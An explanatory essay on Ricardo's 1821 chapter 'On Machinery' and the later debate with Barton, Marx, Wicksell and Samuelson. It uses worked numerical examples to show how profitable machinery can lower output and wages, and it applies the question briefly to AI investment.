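# When profitable machinery lowers output and wages: Ricardo's argument and the case of AI

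## Gross produce, net produce and the fund that pays wages

The machinery question, an old problem in economics, is whether an investment that is profitable for its owner can leave the economy producing less and workers with less to live on. David Ricardo (1772–1823), an English stockbroker, Member of Parliament and one of the founders of economic theory, at first thought it could not. He reasoned that if a machine let stocking makers produce four times as many stockings while customers wanted only twice as many, some makers would lose their jobs, but the capital that had employed them would still exist, and its owner would use it to make something else. He withdrew this view in "On Machinery", a chapter he added in 1821 to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, first published in 1817. There he argued that owners may gain from a machine whose introduction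 shrinks both the country's output and the means of paying its workers.

Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the question, because companies are now building data centres and software to do work that people do for pay. The answer depends on which quantity is meant, since output, workers' total earnings, the average wage and workers' share of income can move in different directions. A fall in one is therefore poor evidence of a fall in another.

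### Ricardo's terms

Ricardo opens the book by dividing a year's output into rent for landowners, profit for owners of capital, and wages for labourers. *Gross produce* is the whole output. *Net produce* is what remains after wages, so it equals profit plus rent. Ricardo traced his old error to the assumption that gross produce must rise whenever net produce rose. He now thought that net produce could grow while gross produce shrank.

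Ricardo did not use the second term quite consistently. In a later chapter he imagines a country whose output is worth £20 million and whose workers need £10 million for bare necessaries. He puts net revenue at £10 million and adds that if the workers received £12, £14 or £15 million, they would hold £2, £4 or £5 million of the net revenue. Net revenue here means the surplus over subsistence, whoever receives it. In "On Machinery" he means the income of owners, which is the relevant sense for asking who gains from a machine. The two definitions agree only when workers earn just subsistence.

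The *wage fund* is the existing stock of food and clothing, or of money to buy them, that employers can advance to workers before selling what those workers produce. The idea comes from an economy in which workers ate the last harvest while they produced the next one, and employers recovered their outlay only after selling the new product. Economists of the time found the average wage by dividing the fund by the number of workers.

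Ricardo wrote that a nation's power to employ labour depends on its gross produce, not its net produce. This is a little loose, because an increase in gross produce that went entirely to owners would add nothing to the fund that pays wages unless they saved it. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, state more exactly that the amount available for employing workers is gross produce minus net produce. In an economy that repeats itself every year, this difference is just enough to refill the fund.

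*Fixed capital* lasts longer than *circulating capital*. A steam engine outlasts a ship, a ship outlasts a labourer's clothes, and the clothes outlast the food. A brewer, with costly buildings and vats, has mostly fixed capital, while a shoemaker, who spends mainly on wages, has mostly circulating capital and gets it back as the shoes sell. Ricardo noticed that the boundary is unclear even for a single good. Wheat that a farmer sows stays in the ground for a year, while wheat that a baker buys is made into bread and sold within a week. Ricardo conceded in a footnote that nobody can draw the line accurately.

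The split between fixed and circulating capital matters because only circulating capital supports labour directly. John Barton, a contemporary whom Ricardo quotes at length, held that the demand for labour depends on the growth of circulating capital alone. He estimated that a piece of British muslin took at least a hundred times as much fixed capital as a similar Indian piece, and at most a hundredth of the circulating capital. He concluded that a country could put all its savings into fixed capital without creating any new demand for workers. Ricardo accepted much of this analysis, but thought that more capital would always increase the demand for labour, though in a diminishing ratio.

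### The same quantities in modern national accounts

Statisticians now measure economies by an international standard, the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), which the UN's Economic and Social Council adopted in June 2025. They start from value added, the value of what a business produces minus the materials and services it uses up. Gross domestic product (GDP) is roughly the sum of value added across the economy. The United Nations' *Chapter 1*, the draft introduction to the standard, explains that subtracting depreciation (the value that equipment loses during the period) and the depletion of natural resources from GDP gives net domestic product.

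Ricardo used "gross" to mean before subtracting wages, whereas in modern usage it means before subtracting depreciation. His gross produce is therefore closest to *net* domestic product. Karl Marx objected in *Theories of Surplus Value* that Ricardo divides the whole product into wages, profit and rent and forgets the part that must replace worn-out equipment and used-up materials. Whether or not the criticism is fair, a total made up entirely of incomes excludes those replacements, as net domestic product does. Ricardo also counts the yield of his machine only after deducting its repairs.

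The choice between gross and net matters more when equipment wears out or becomes obsolete quickly, as computer chips do. Suppose that GDP rises 4%, from 100 to 104, while depreciation rises from 15 to 21. Net domestic product then falls from 85 to 83. The United Nations' *Report of the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts* (2023), which set out the recommendations for the new standard, names the change in net domestic product as the conceptually preferred measure of growth, for use alongside GDP. Both measures have to be in real terms, with price changes removed. Ricardo similarly specifies, in the conclusions to his chapter, that by gross produce he means a quantity of commodities and not their value.

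Ricardo's gross produce does not exactly match net domestic product. In "On Machinery" he measures gross produce in food and necessaries, which leaves out machines under construction, whereas national accountants count a new machine as output. Meacci, in *The Machinery Question*, similarly distinguishes national revenue, which consists of consumption goods, from national product, which also includes equipment. In a year when workers build machines instead of growing food, Ricardo's gross produce falls, but net domestic product need not.

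The other mismatch is in how servants' work is counted. Ricardo held that an owner who spends £10,000 on servants creates more employment than one who spends it on furniture, but that the country's gross revenue is the same either way, because he did not count servants' work as produce. Modern statisticians count that work as output and the servants' pay as wages. If owners spend their gains from machinery on personal services, modern figures for both output and wages will be higher than Ricardo's would be.

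Net produce corresponds to what accountants call operating surplus, after subtracting depreciation. The United Nations draft defines operating surplus as value added minus employees' pay and taxes on production, before the business pays any interest or rent. Landlords, lenders and shareholders are all paid out of it, as they are out of net produce. The income of self-employed people is hard to classify because it combines a wage with a profit, and statisticians have to guess at the proportions.

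The accounts do not list the wage fund separately. Later economists abandoned the idea that the sum available for wages is fixed for the year, since employers can also pay workers out of current sales or borrowed money. The closest modern figure is the total real pay of all workers, which is a flow.

The category of fixed capital still applies almost unchanged, though it can take some care to see who holds it. The United Nations report recommends treating a software subscription as the purchase of a service, unless a long-term licence makes it more like an asset. So a law firm that pays monthly for an AI model is buying an input, much as it buys electricity, and the fixed capital is the data centre of the company that runs the model.

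### Why owners go by net produce alone

To an owner, wages are a cost. Ricardo describes a man who makes a profit of £2,000 a year on £20,000 of capital. As long as his profit stays at £2,000, it is "quite indifferent" to him whether his capital employs a hundred men or a thousand, or whether the product sells for £10,000 or £20,000. Similarly, Freni and Salvadori state that a firm adopts a new technique if it promises extra profit at the prices that held before the innovation. The firm does not consider the country's output or what the dismissed workers later earn.

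In the 1817 edition Ricardo had gone further and suggested that the nation's interest was the same as the owner's. In his example, five million men produce food and clothing for ten million people, so the surplus supports five million others. If it took seven million men to produce enough for twelve million, the surplus would still support five million, and the country could pay no more in taxes and raise no larger army. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say took this to mean that the happiness of the extra people counted for nothing. Ricardo replied that Say had misunderstood his argument, which was a response to Adam Smith's defence of a large gross produce on grounds of national power.

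The machinery chapter draws a more troubling conclusion from the same indifference. Owners who care only about net produce have no reason to reject a machine that raises it but lowers gross produce. Total output is owners' income plus wages, so it falls only if total wages drop by more than owners gain. Owners ignore the change in wages, but this usually does no harm, because workers whom one firm lets go find work of similar value at another, which then pays them the wages the first firm saved. Any modern version of Ricardo's argument therefore has to explain why other firms do not replace the lost wages.

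### Four measures that can fall separately

*Total output* is what the economy produces in a period, in real terms and net of what it uses up in producing it. The *wage bill* is the total real pay of all workers. The *average real wage* is the wage bill divided by the amount of labour employed, and the *labour share* is the wage bill as a percentage of total output. In symbols, with *Y* for output, *W* for the wage bill, *s* for the labour share, *w* for the average real wage and *L* for employment:

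*W* = *s* × *Y* = *w* × *L*

The table starts from an output of 100, a labour share of 60% and 100 workers. Its last two columns show the two extreme cases, in which the wage bill changes entirely through pay or entirely through the number of jobs.

| Case | Total output | Labour share | Wage bill | Owners' income | Average real wage if all 100 keep their jobs | Workers employed if the wage stays at 0.60 |
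|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 100 |
| Output up, wage bill unchanged | 120 | 50% | 60 | 60 | 0.60 | 100 |
| Output up, wage bill down | 110 | 50% | 55 | 55 | 0.55 | 92 |
| Ricardo's case | 80 | 44% | 35 | 45 | 0.35 | 58 |

When output grows to 120 and the labour share falls from 60% to 50%, total wages stay at 60. All of the growth goes to owners, which may be unfair, but workers as a group can buy as much as before. This fall in the share lowers the wage bill only if output grows by less than 20%. An economy growing at 2% a year grows by that much in about nine years, so pay can hold steady or rise while the labour share slowly falls.

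With output at 110, the same drop in the share does cost workers money. Ricardo described this case too. He wrote that a farmer with a hundred men might get a greater return by feeding horses with the food of fifty of them. The farm's total produce could then rise while its demand for labour fell.

The economy shrinks only in the last row, where owners gain 5 and workers lose 25, so output falls by 20. "On Machinery" is known for this result. Ricardo's own example is more extreme, with gross produce halving while profit stays the same.

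If owners' income does not drop, as in Ricardo's problem, a fall in output must come out of wages, and a fall in wages must lower the labour share. "Total output falls" is therefore a much stronger claim than "the wage bill falls", which is in turn stronger than "the labour share falls". If owners' income can drop, these inferences may fail. In a recession that takes output from 100 to 95 and owners' income from 40 to 35, the wage bill stays at 60 and the labour share rises to 63%. The reverse inferences do not hold either, because the labour share can fall without workers earning less, and workers can earn less without the economy producing less.

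The average real wage does not fit this ranking, because it depends on how many people are still in work. If the wage bill falls to 55 and employment falls to 80, the average wage rises from 0.60 to about 0.69, even though total wages have fallen, because the fifth of workers who lost their jobs are no longer counted. The table allows the loss to fall on jobs or on wages, and readers of Ricardo have described both. Freni and Salvadori hold the wage at one unit of corn, so the whole loss falls on jobs, whereas Meacci describes a real wage that falls to less than half. Ricardo himself wrote both of a "redundant" population and of distress and poverty among labourers. His argument determines the size of the wage fund but not how it is divided among workers.

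## How a machine can keep up profits while output halves

### How Ricardo changed his mind

Ricardo came to this argument late. In an 1815 essay, he wrote that no one still questioned that improved machinery tends to raise real wages. He reasoned, as in the stocking example, that the capital that used to pay the dismissed workers still exists. In Liberty Fund's *Editor’s Intro to Principles of Political Economy*, Piero Sraffa, the editor of Ricardo's collected works, traces how Ricardo gave up this view.

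John Barton wrote to Ricardo with an objection in the spring of 1817, shortly after the first edition of the *Principles* came out. Barton compared two ways of spending £1,000 at a profit of 10%. An owner who spends it on hiring cloth workers puts £1,100 worth of cloth on the market. An owner who spends it on a steam engine makes the same profit but adds only £100 worth. In his reply of 20 May, Ricardo agreed that the engine would give less lasting employment and that society would produce £1,000 less in goods. But he argued that the workers would have consumed that £1,000 themselves, so society's clear gain was £100 either way. He also doubted that the case could really occur, since an engine needs people to run it, supply its coal and repair it.

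This reply already contains much of the 1821 argument. Ricardo accepted that investing in machines could lead to a smaller gross produce and less demand for labour than investing the same amount in wages. He counted neither as a loss because he judged by net produce.

Barton made his case in a pamphlet written in June 1817 and published later that year. It did not persuade Ricardo at the time. On 16 December 1819 the House of Commons debated a scheme by the mill owner Robert Owen to employ the poor, and Ricardo, by then a member, told the House that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". According to Hansard, the record of debates, he added that if manufacturers made more cotton or cloth than was profitable, they would move their time and capital to some other purpose. In 1820 the economist J. R. McCulloch reviewed Barton's pamphlet favourably, and Ricardo wrote to correct him.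 McCulloch accepted Ricardo's view and defended it in print in March 1821, just after Ricardo had abandoned it. He complained bitterly when he saw Ricardo's new chapter. Ricardo answered that its truths seemed to him as demonstrable as those of geometry.

Ricardo seems to have changed his mind between 29 November 1820, when he apparently still held his old view, and 12 March 1821, when Thomas Malthus mentioned the new one in a letter. Historians disagree about the cause. Marx credited Barton. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think events are a more likely explanation. Ricardo sat on a parliamentary committee on the poor laws from 1819, when handloom weavers were protesting about their falling pay. They reason that he had already considered and rejected Barton's argument, so something else must have persuaded him. They mistakenly place the rejection during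 the drafting of the first edition, which had been out for a month when Ricardo wrote to Barton, but this error doesn't undermine their main point.

The timing is a bigger difficulty for them. The weavers' protests peaked in 1818 and 1819, but Ricardo was still denying in 1820 that machinery reduced the demand for labour. "On Machinery" mentions neither weavers nor power looms. Ricardo met Barton's argument again twice in 1820, in McCulloch's review and in a new book by Malthus that quoted it. In his notes on that book, Ricardo wrote that a capitalist does not care whether his capital is fixed or circulating, but that it matters greatly to people who live by wages. The diarist J. L. Mallet, whom Sraffa quotes in the Liberty Fund introduction, recorded that he had raised an objection about machinery at Ricardo's dinner table in about 1820, and that Ricardo later told him it had led to the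 new chapter. The weavers' distress may well have made Ricardo more willing to listen, but the recorded steps towards his change of mind are Barton's argument and Mallet's objection.

Ricardo kept to his new view. According to Hansard, he told the Commons in May 1823, a few months before he died, that the extensive use of machinery must harm workers to some degree.

### The example year by year

Ricardo imagines a capitalist who is both a farmer and a manufacturer of necessaries. He has £7,000 in buildings and implements, and £13,000 in food and other necessaries. Each year he pays his workers £13,000 and sells them the necessaries for the same sum, so in effect he feeds and clothes them. By the end of the year they have produced necessaries worth £15,000. He consumes £2,000 of this as his profit and begins the next year with £13,000.

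One year he sets half of his men to build a machine, while the other half produce necessaries as usual.

| £ | Before | Building year | Each year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capital at the start | 7,000 | 7,000 | 14,500 |
| Wage fund at the start | 13,000 | 13,000 | 5,500 |
| Total capital at the start | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Necessaries produced | 15,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| New machine produced | 0 | 7,500 | 0 |
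| Output including the machine | 15,000 | 15,000 | 7,500 |
| Profit, which the owner consumes | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | 13,000 | 5,500 | 5,500 |

The machine is worth £7,500 because its builders received £6,500 in wages and the owner expects £1,000 in profit, his usual 10% on the £10,000 (half his capital) that he used to make it. At the end of the building year he has £7,000 of old equipment, a £7,500 machine and £7,500 of necessaries. After consuming his £2,000 profit, he still has £20,000 of capital, but only £5,500 of it can now pay wages. If a worker costs £10 a year, he can employ 550 men instead of 1,300.

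This answers Ricardo's earlier argument. The capital that employed the other 750 men still exists, but it is now a machine, which can't feed workers.

The machine raises output per worker by 18%, from about £11.50 to £13.60. Total output still halves because the owner can afford less than half as many workers, and the gain per worker is far too small to make up for the loss. The wage bill falls by 58% and the labour share falls from 87% to 73%, while the average wage of those still in work does not change.

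Modern national accounts would record the fall in output a year later than Ricardo does. In the year the machine is built, Ricardo's gross produce drops to £7,500, but output in the national accounts stays at £15,000 because it includes the new machine. Employment is also unchanged that year, because all 1,300 men are living on what they produced the year before. Output in the accounts falls only in the following year, when the machine is finished and the owner has no food to pay the men who built it. Until then, the only sign of trouble is the small stock of necessaries left at the end of the building year.

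### Why an owner would install the machine

The owner makes £2,000 on £20,000 both before and after, so the table doesn't explain why he would go to the trouble of installing the machine. Ricardo asks why the owner should mind a smaller gross produce, but that explains only why he would not refuse the machine.

Freni and Salvadori solve the puzzle by adding land, which Ricardo leaves out of the example even though his capitalist is a farmer. They suppose three grades of land and measure everything in corn. An outlay of 100 (35 of equipment, which never wears out, and 65 of wages) yields 117.5 of corn on the best land, 80 on the middling land and 75 on the worst. Farmers pay no rent on the worst land in use, which economists call marginal. A farmer there gets back the 65 he paid in wages and 10 more, so his profit is 10%. Farmers compete for the better land, raising rents until they make only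 10% there too. Landlords then receive 42.5 per outlay on the best land and 5 on the middling land. Rents total 1,100, and Ricardo's 15,000 is what remains after farmers have paid them.

Now suppose the new machine is useful only on the middling land. The first farmer to install it still pays the old rent, and his crop more than covers his costs and the usual 10% profit. This surplus, which Freni and Salvadori call *A*, is his motive for installing the machine. Other farmers then bid for the same land, raising its total rent from 250 to 250 + *A*. Farmers' profit rate returns to 10% because nothing has changed on the marginal land. Net produce has increased by *A*, and landlords receive all of the increase.

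In the reconstruction, 7,500 jobs are lost (at one unit of corn per job). Of these, 3,250 are on the middling land, which the machine and some of the old equipment now work without any labourers. The other 4,250 are on the marginal land, where no one has installed any machinery, so counting job losses only on farms with machines would miss more than half of them. Farmers cultivate only 4,200 units of marginal land instead of 8,450, because the capital that employed people on the rest has gone into the machine or is used alongside it.

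Freni and Salvadori do not claim that Ricardo had exactly this in mind. They find that the example also works if the machine makes a luxury that workers never buy. The first maker earns an extra profit until competition lowers the price. The gain then goes to the people who buy the luxury, and the profit rate in farming does not change.

The case of a clothier needs a further and rather implausible assumption, although Ricardo thought it would be no different. Workers wear cloth, so a cheaper way of making it lowers the cost of employing anyone at a given real wage, and profits rise throughout the economy. With profits above the level at which saving stops, owners begin to save and the wage fund grows. To keep the profit rate at 10%, one has to assume that the new method costs exactly as much as the old one at existing prices. At this point, which economists call a switch point, the clothier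 has no reason to change methods.

If the clothier does mechanise, Ricardo's arithmetic holds. In Freni and Salvadori's example, a farmer and a clothier each have capital of 20,000, and together they pay 26,000 in wages. The clothier puts half of his men to work building a machine, so he makes half as much cloth. The farmer used to trade corn for cloth, and the clothier passed the corn on to his workers. This trade now shrinks, and the farmer has to move some of his capital into making cloth by the old method. The combined output of corn and cloth falls from 30,000 to 22,500, and wages fall from 26,000 to 18,500. The loss is 7,500, as in the first example, but it is now 29% of the wage bill instead of 58%, because only one of the two businesses has mechanised.

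Freni and Salvadori think the switch point is too strong an assumption to be of much interest in itself. They suggest that Ricardo had in mind a machine slightly better than the old method, which would raise profits a little and start some growth, though perhaps not enough to re-employ everyone. This seems reasonable, but they do not work out an example.

### What would undo the harm

A more productive machine could restore total output to £15,000, but it would have to raise net produce to £9,500, nearly five times its old level, because wages after the building year are £5,500.

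Even a full recovery in output does not by itself help the workers. If the owners consume the whole £9,500, the wage bill stays at £5,500 and the labour share falls to 37%. The wage fund returns to £13,000 only if the owners save £7,500 and advance it as wages, which would leave them the same £2,000 to live on as before. They would have to save this sum only once, provided the rehired workers had tools and produced enough each year to replace the fund.

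Ricardo wrote that the owners could employ the whole population again if net produce became as large as gross produce used to be, which means £15,000. This condition is stricter than necessary, because £9,500 is enough on his figures. Later in the chapter he sets too weak a condition, concluding that all classes gain as long as gross produce does not fall. His own example of the horses contradicts this, because the farm produces more and still needs fewer men.

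Owners could also create jobs by spending their gains. Freni and Salvadori calculate that an extra rent of 8,250 would restore employment if landlords spent it on luxuries made by labour alone.

### The premises

The result depends on several premises, some of which Ricardo did not state:

- The owner builds the machine out of the wage fund, by moving workers from producing necessaries to construction. If he paid for it from new savings, the existing fund would stay intact and would only grow more slowly.
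- Employers pay wages in advance, out of necessaries that they already have. They cannot borrow or import food to cover the gap.
- Owners consume their whole income, so that the fund does not rebuild itself. Ricardo expected that in practice their savings would restore it before long.
- The real wage does not adjust, so a smaller fund means fewer jobs. Knut Wicksell later rejected this premise, and Paul Samuelson came to Ricardo's defence.
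- No other employer has spare funds with which to hire the dismissed workers. The single capitalist stands for the whole economy.

Ricardo gave up the first of these near the end of the chapter. He wrote that he had supposed a sudden discovery in order to make the principle clear, but that real discoveries are gradual and mostly affect how owners invest new savings. This is a large concession, because the wage fund need not shrink if owners don't divert existing capital.

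Freni and Salvadori think some of the harm would remain even if farmers built only a few machines in the first year. Rents would not rise at once, early adopters would keep their extra profit, and capital would grow. They expect employment to end up higher than in the original example but still below where it began. This is a judgement, as they do not calculate the path to that result. They also point out that Ricardo chose strong assumptions to isolate one effect, so the assumptions do not mean the outcome is rare. That is true, but we cannot infer from his example that the outcome is common either.

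### Ricardo's conclusions and Marx's objection

Ricardo concluded that useful machinery always increases net produce, measured in goods, and that this gives owners enough reason to install it even if gross produce falls. He therefore wrote that workers' opinion that machinery often harms them "is conformable to the correct principles of political economy" and does not come from prejudice or error. At one point he says he wishes to prove only that machinery *may* reduce gross produce, but his formal conclusion is that it "may, and frequently must" do so, and nothing in the example supports "frequently".

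Ricardo nevertheless opposed discouraging machinery. Owners who could not use it at home would take their capital abroad, where it would employ no one in Britain. A country that refused machines while others adopted them might also end up exchanging goods that took it two days' labour to make for goods that took one day's labour elsewhere. Hollander (2019) calls Ricardo's about-turn only "apparent" and finds him on both sides of the question even within this chapter. But the two positions are compatible, because banning a machine that harms workers can harm them more than the machine does.

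Marx admired Ricardo's honesty in changing his mind but thought the new argument was still badly made. His complaint that Ricardo forgets the capital used up in production applies here too, because the example includes nothing to replace the original £7,000 of equipment. Marx supposes the machine loses a tenth of its value each year, or £750. The yearly product must then be worth £8,250: £5,500 to replace the wage fund, £2,000 of profit and £750 for wear.

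This correction alone changes little. In modern terms, output is £8,250 before depreciation and £7,500 after it, both far below £15,000.

Marx used the number to make a more damaging objection. If the 550 remaining men and the machine produce the same quantity of necessaries as 1,300 men did before, competition brings the price of the whole quantity down from £15,000 to £8,250. Measured in goods, gross produce has not fallen, yet the owner has only £5,500 for wages and the 750 men are still out of work. Marx concluded that Ricardo was wrong to confine the harm to cases in which gross produce falls. He thought that in most cases output would stay the same or grow, and owners would consume goods that used to go to workers. He accepted that output could fall in farming, for instance when sheep replaced corn, but found it "preposterous" to extend this to industry, where machines usually raise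 output and manufacturers can sell the extra goods abroad.

Marx also objected that Ricardo considers only workers who already have a capitalist employer. Many early machines displaced hand spinners and small peasants who owned their tools. Those tools lost their value, so part of the old capital disappeared.

Marx's version separates output from wages more clearly than Ricardo's, but it depends on what happens to money wages. If they stay at £10, each of the 550 men can buy about 80% more than before, because prices have fallen by 45%, but the real wage bill falls by nearly a quarter. If money wages fall by the same proportion as prices, each worker can buy as much as before, and £5,500 is enough to pay about 1,000 men. Marx allowed that lower money wages would bring back "a small number" of the dismissed workers, but on his figures they could bring back 450 of the 750.

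## Whether lower wages bring displaced workers back

In Ricardo's £20,000 example, 750 people lose their jobs and the wage does not change. In an ordinary labour market, the 750 would offer to work for less, and other employers would probably hire some of them. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell (1851–1926) based an influential objection on this. He accepted that a labour-saving machine can lower wages, but argued in 1901 that under free competition it cannot lower total output. In *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988), the American economist Paul Samuelson defended Ricardo by showing that output can fall even when every market clears, provided that the number of workers shrinks when wages fall.

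### Wicksell's objection

Wicksell first assumes that land and labour produce everything, without capital. A landowner hires workers until the last one adds only as much to the harvest as he is paid. Economists call this addition the worker's *marginal product*, and competition brings everyone's wage into line with it. A machine can raise total output while reducing what one more worker adds, and the wage then falls.

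His example has ten equal estates. Each employs 100 labourers at 500 shillings a year and grows crops worth 100,000 shillings, so the owner keeps 50,000. A new method then allows one owner to grow 77,500 shillings' worth with 50 labourers. His output falls by more than a fifth, but his wage bill halves to 25,000, so his profit rises to 52,500. If all ten owners did the same, total output would fall from 1,000,000 to 775,000 and Ricardo would be right.

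Wicksell argues that the estates will not all mechanise. The 50 dismissed workers compete for jobs and the wage falls, say to 450 shillings. At that wage, each of the other nine estates can profitably hire five more people, and the mechanised estate rehires the remaining five.

| Shillings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 500 | 450 |
| Output of each estate using the old method | 100,000 | 102,400 |
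| Output of the mechanised estate | – | 79,900 |
| Profit of every estate | 50,000 | 55,150 |
| Total wages | 500,000 | 450,000 |
| Total output | 1,000,000 | 1,001,500 |

Lower wages raise profits most for owners who use the most labour, so the old method is now as profitable as the new one and no one else has a reason to switch. Output has risen by 0.15%, while workers have lost a tenth of their pay.

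An invention adds a method of production without removing any. The same land and workers could still produce what they did before, so their maximum output cannot have fallen. Wicksell also showed with algebra that competition leads to this maximum. He divided a fixed area of land and a fixed number of workers between two methods to maximise total output, and found that the wage and the rent per acre must then be the same under both. Competition produces the same equality, because workers leave employers who pay less and landowners leave methods that yield less.

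Lower wages bring displaced workers back into work only if wages are free to fall, those workers can move to other employers, those employers respond to cheaper labour by hiring, and everybody keeps working at the lower wage.

Economists have questioned most of these assumptions. Acypreste and Mollo (2021), in *A questão da maquinaria em Ricardo, Marx e Wicksell*, think that free movement between industries was easier to defend in the less specialised economies of Wicksell's time than it is now. *Technical Change, Effective Demand and Employment* rejects the claim that the market will re-employ displaced workers, citing the capital critique. Equipment is a product whose price changes when wages change, so a lower wage does not always make the method with more labour cheaper. Freni and Salvadori draw on the same debate to point out that a new technique can tie up more capital for each unit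 of income, so that a given capital supports a smaller total income even though profit has risen. Neither difficulty arises in Wicksell's example, which has no capital, and he would have needed a further argument to extend his result to economies with capital.

The last premise, that the number of workers is fixed, is the easiest to overlook because it enters the algebra as a constant. Wicksell's result is very sensitive to it. His machine adds 1,500 shillings to total output, and each of the last workers hired adds about 460. If four workers in a thousand gave up work when their pay fell by a tenth, the country would produce less than before the invention.

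### A machine that competes for land

An invented example, simpler than Wicksell's and not taken from either economist, gives both his result and Samuelson's. A country has 100 acres and 100 workers, and its output is

output = 2 × √(acres × workers)

which comes to 200. One more worker would add about 1 and so would one more acre. Competition therefore sets the wage at 1 and the rent at 1 per acre, and workers and landowners receive 100 each.

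Now suppose someone invents a machine that yields 1.2 per acre after upkeep and needs no labour. Owners who were getting 1 per acre start switching their land to machines, and the workers move onto the remaining farmed land. With more workers on each acre, farmed land earns a higher rent and each worker adds less. Owners stop switching when farmed land also earns 1.2 per acre, which happens at 1.44 workers per acre. By then the wage has fallen to 0.83.

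If all 100 people keep working, they farm 69.4 acres and produce 166.7. Machines on the other 30.6 acres produce 36.7. Total output is 203.3, of which 120 is rent and 83.3 is wages. This is Wicksell's case, in which output is slightly higher and workers are a sixth poorer.

Suppose instead that nobody can live on less than 1, or that nobody will work for less. At a wage of 1, someone employing workers can pay at most 1 for an acre, while someone using machines can pay 1.2, so all the land goes to machines. Gross produce (total output) falls from 200 to 120, while net produce (the owners' income) rises from 100 to 120, as Ricardo said could happen. No employer is short of funds, and no one is looking for work at the going wage because it is below what anyone will accept.

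Although the old method still works as well as ever, the workers cannot carry on as before because they need land, and the land now has a more profitable use. Wicksell noticed that it would make no difference if the workers ran the farms themselves, as long as they had to rent the land at the market price. If each of the 100 workers had owned an acre, however, the machine would have raised each one's income from 2 (1 in wages and 1 in rent) to 2.03.

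### Samuelson's answer

Samuelson argued that Ricardo had assumed something like the second case, since he supposed that the supply of labour adjusts until the wage returns to subsistence. Samuelson found that, on this assumption, Ricardo could validly conclude that population could fall, and total wages could fall by more than rent and interest together rose, so that gross produce went down. Samuelson used an example with robots to show where Wicksell had gone wrong, and followed the paper with another in 1989, *Ricardo Was Right!*. Olesen writes in *On Machinery* that Samuelson's conclusion went against the general view among economists that Ricardo's argument had failed.

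Ricardo's subsistence wage is the wage at which the population stays the same size, which may be well above what keeps a person alive. Davis (1993), in *Ricardo's Theory of Profit and the Third Edition of the Principles*, quotes his definition of the natural price of labour as what workers need "to subsist and to perpetuate their race, without either increase or diminution". Ricardo added that it depends on a people's habits and customs, and differs between countries and periods.

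Acypreste and Mollo report how Samuelson wrote this down. With subsistence set at 1 and the wage called *w*, the number of workers changes in each period by

*a* × (*w* − 1)

where *a* is a positive number for how fast population responds. When the wage is below 1 the population falls, and when it is above 1 the population grows.

In the land example the wage drops to 0.83. If *a* is 6, the country then loses one worker a year. Output is 203.3 just after the machine arrives, then falls back to 200 after four years, about 162 after fifty and 120 after a hundred. Wicksell describes the start of this path and Samuelson the end, so to some extent they were answering different questions.

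Wages do not rise as the population shrinks, because each time a worker goes, owners turn another 0.69 acres over to machines, and those who remain are just as crowded as before. Normally, fewer workers would share the same land, so each would add more and earn more, and the decline would stop. It would also stop sooner if the machine did not suit all the land. With 40 acres that only people could farm, the population would settle at 40 workers earning 1 each. Total output would be 152, still well below 200, and owners would receive 112.

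The result does not depend on a temporary disruption. Ricardo hoped that owners would save part of their larger income and use it to hire more people. According to Acypreste and Mollo, Samuelson replied that saving and the demand for labour are not directly connected, because owners can put their savings into more machines. Rapid saving might then speed up what Samuelson called "the euthanasia and genocide of human labo[u]r".

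Some historians of economics doubt that this is what Ricardo meant. *Professor Samuelson on Sraffa and the classical economists* calls Samuelson's interpretation of the chapter highly questionable, because the classical theory of wages allowed for unemployment in normal competitive conditions. Ricardo's phrase "thrown out of employment" gives this objection some support, since it suggests workers without jobs rather than a smaller population working at the old wage. Hansson (1983), in *Wicksell's Critique of Ricardo's Chapter "On Machinery"*, sees the original dispute as illustrating how classical and neoclassical economists differ in method. The land example shows the main difference, as Ricardo takes the wage as given and lets the number of workers vary, while Wicksell does the reverse. Samuelson's logic is sound if labour supply responds as he assumes, whatever Ricardo had in mind.

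Humphrey (2004), in *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change*, describes Ricardo's machine as doing permanent harm because it pushes wages below subsistence and decimates the workforce. It is unclear whether the workforce ever responded to wages in this way. Acypreste and Mollo report that Humphrey also thinks an unlimited supply of labour at a subsistence wage was already a poor description of the English labour market in Ricardo's day, and is a worse one now. Britain's population was growing fast when Ricardo wrote.

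Wicksell answered the subsistence-wage argument by pointing out that pay can stay below subsistence as long as someone else makes up the difference, as English parishes did through poor relief around 1800. People who receive relief can keep working, so output need not fall. This is a good answer to the version of the argument in which low pay kills people or prevents births, but it does not help much if people stop working for other reasons.

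### How many workers have to leave

The *labour supply elasticity* is the percentage by which people change how much work they offer when the real wage changes by 1%. Wicksell's argument assumes that it is zero, and Samuelson's reading of Ricardo makes it unlimited in the long run. Neither extreme is realistic. In the land example, the wage after the machine is 0.83 as long as anyone farms, and rents total 120 in every case. Total output is 120 plus 0.83 for each person still working, so it drops below 200 once fewer than 96 of the original 100 remain.

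| Labour supply elasticity | Workers | Total wages | Total rents | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 0 (Wicksell) | 100 | 83.3 | 120 | 203.3 |
| 0.22 | 96 | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 91.3 | 76.1 | 120 | 196.1 |
| 1 | 83.3 | 69.4 | 120 | 189.4 |
| Unlimited (Samuelson) | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

So output falls if the elasticity is above about 0.22. This figure applies only to this example and is not an estimate for any real economy. It depends mainly on how much better the machine is than the old method.

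A machine that yields 1.01 per acre is only just worth having. It raises rents from 100 to 101 and lowers the wage by about 1%, so 100 workers together lose almost exactly 1. If everyone keeps working, total output rises by only 0.01. If a single worker left, output would fall by about 0.99, roughly a hundred times that gain. With an elasticity of 0.1, one worker in a thousand would leave, which is already enough to turn the gain into a loss.

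The same holds for any machine close to the margin. Let the machine yield *m* per acre, and let *e* be the elasticity. The wage becomes 1/*m*, rents become 100*m*, and

output = 100 × (*m* + *m*^−(1 + *e*))

If *m* exceeds 1 by a small amount *x*, rents rise by 100*x* and the wage bill falls by about 100*x* × (1 + *e*). Output therefore changes by about −100*xe*, which is negative for any elasticity above zero. The gain Wicksell proved also occurs, but it is only about 100*x*², far smaller when *x* is small.

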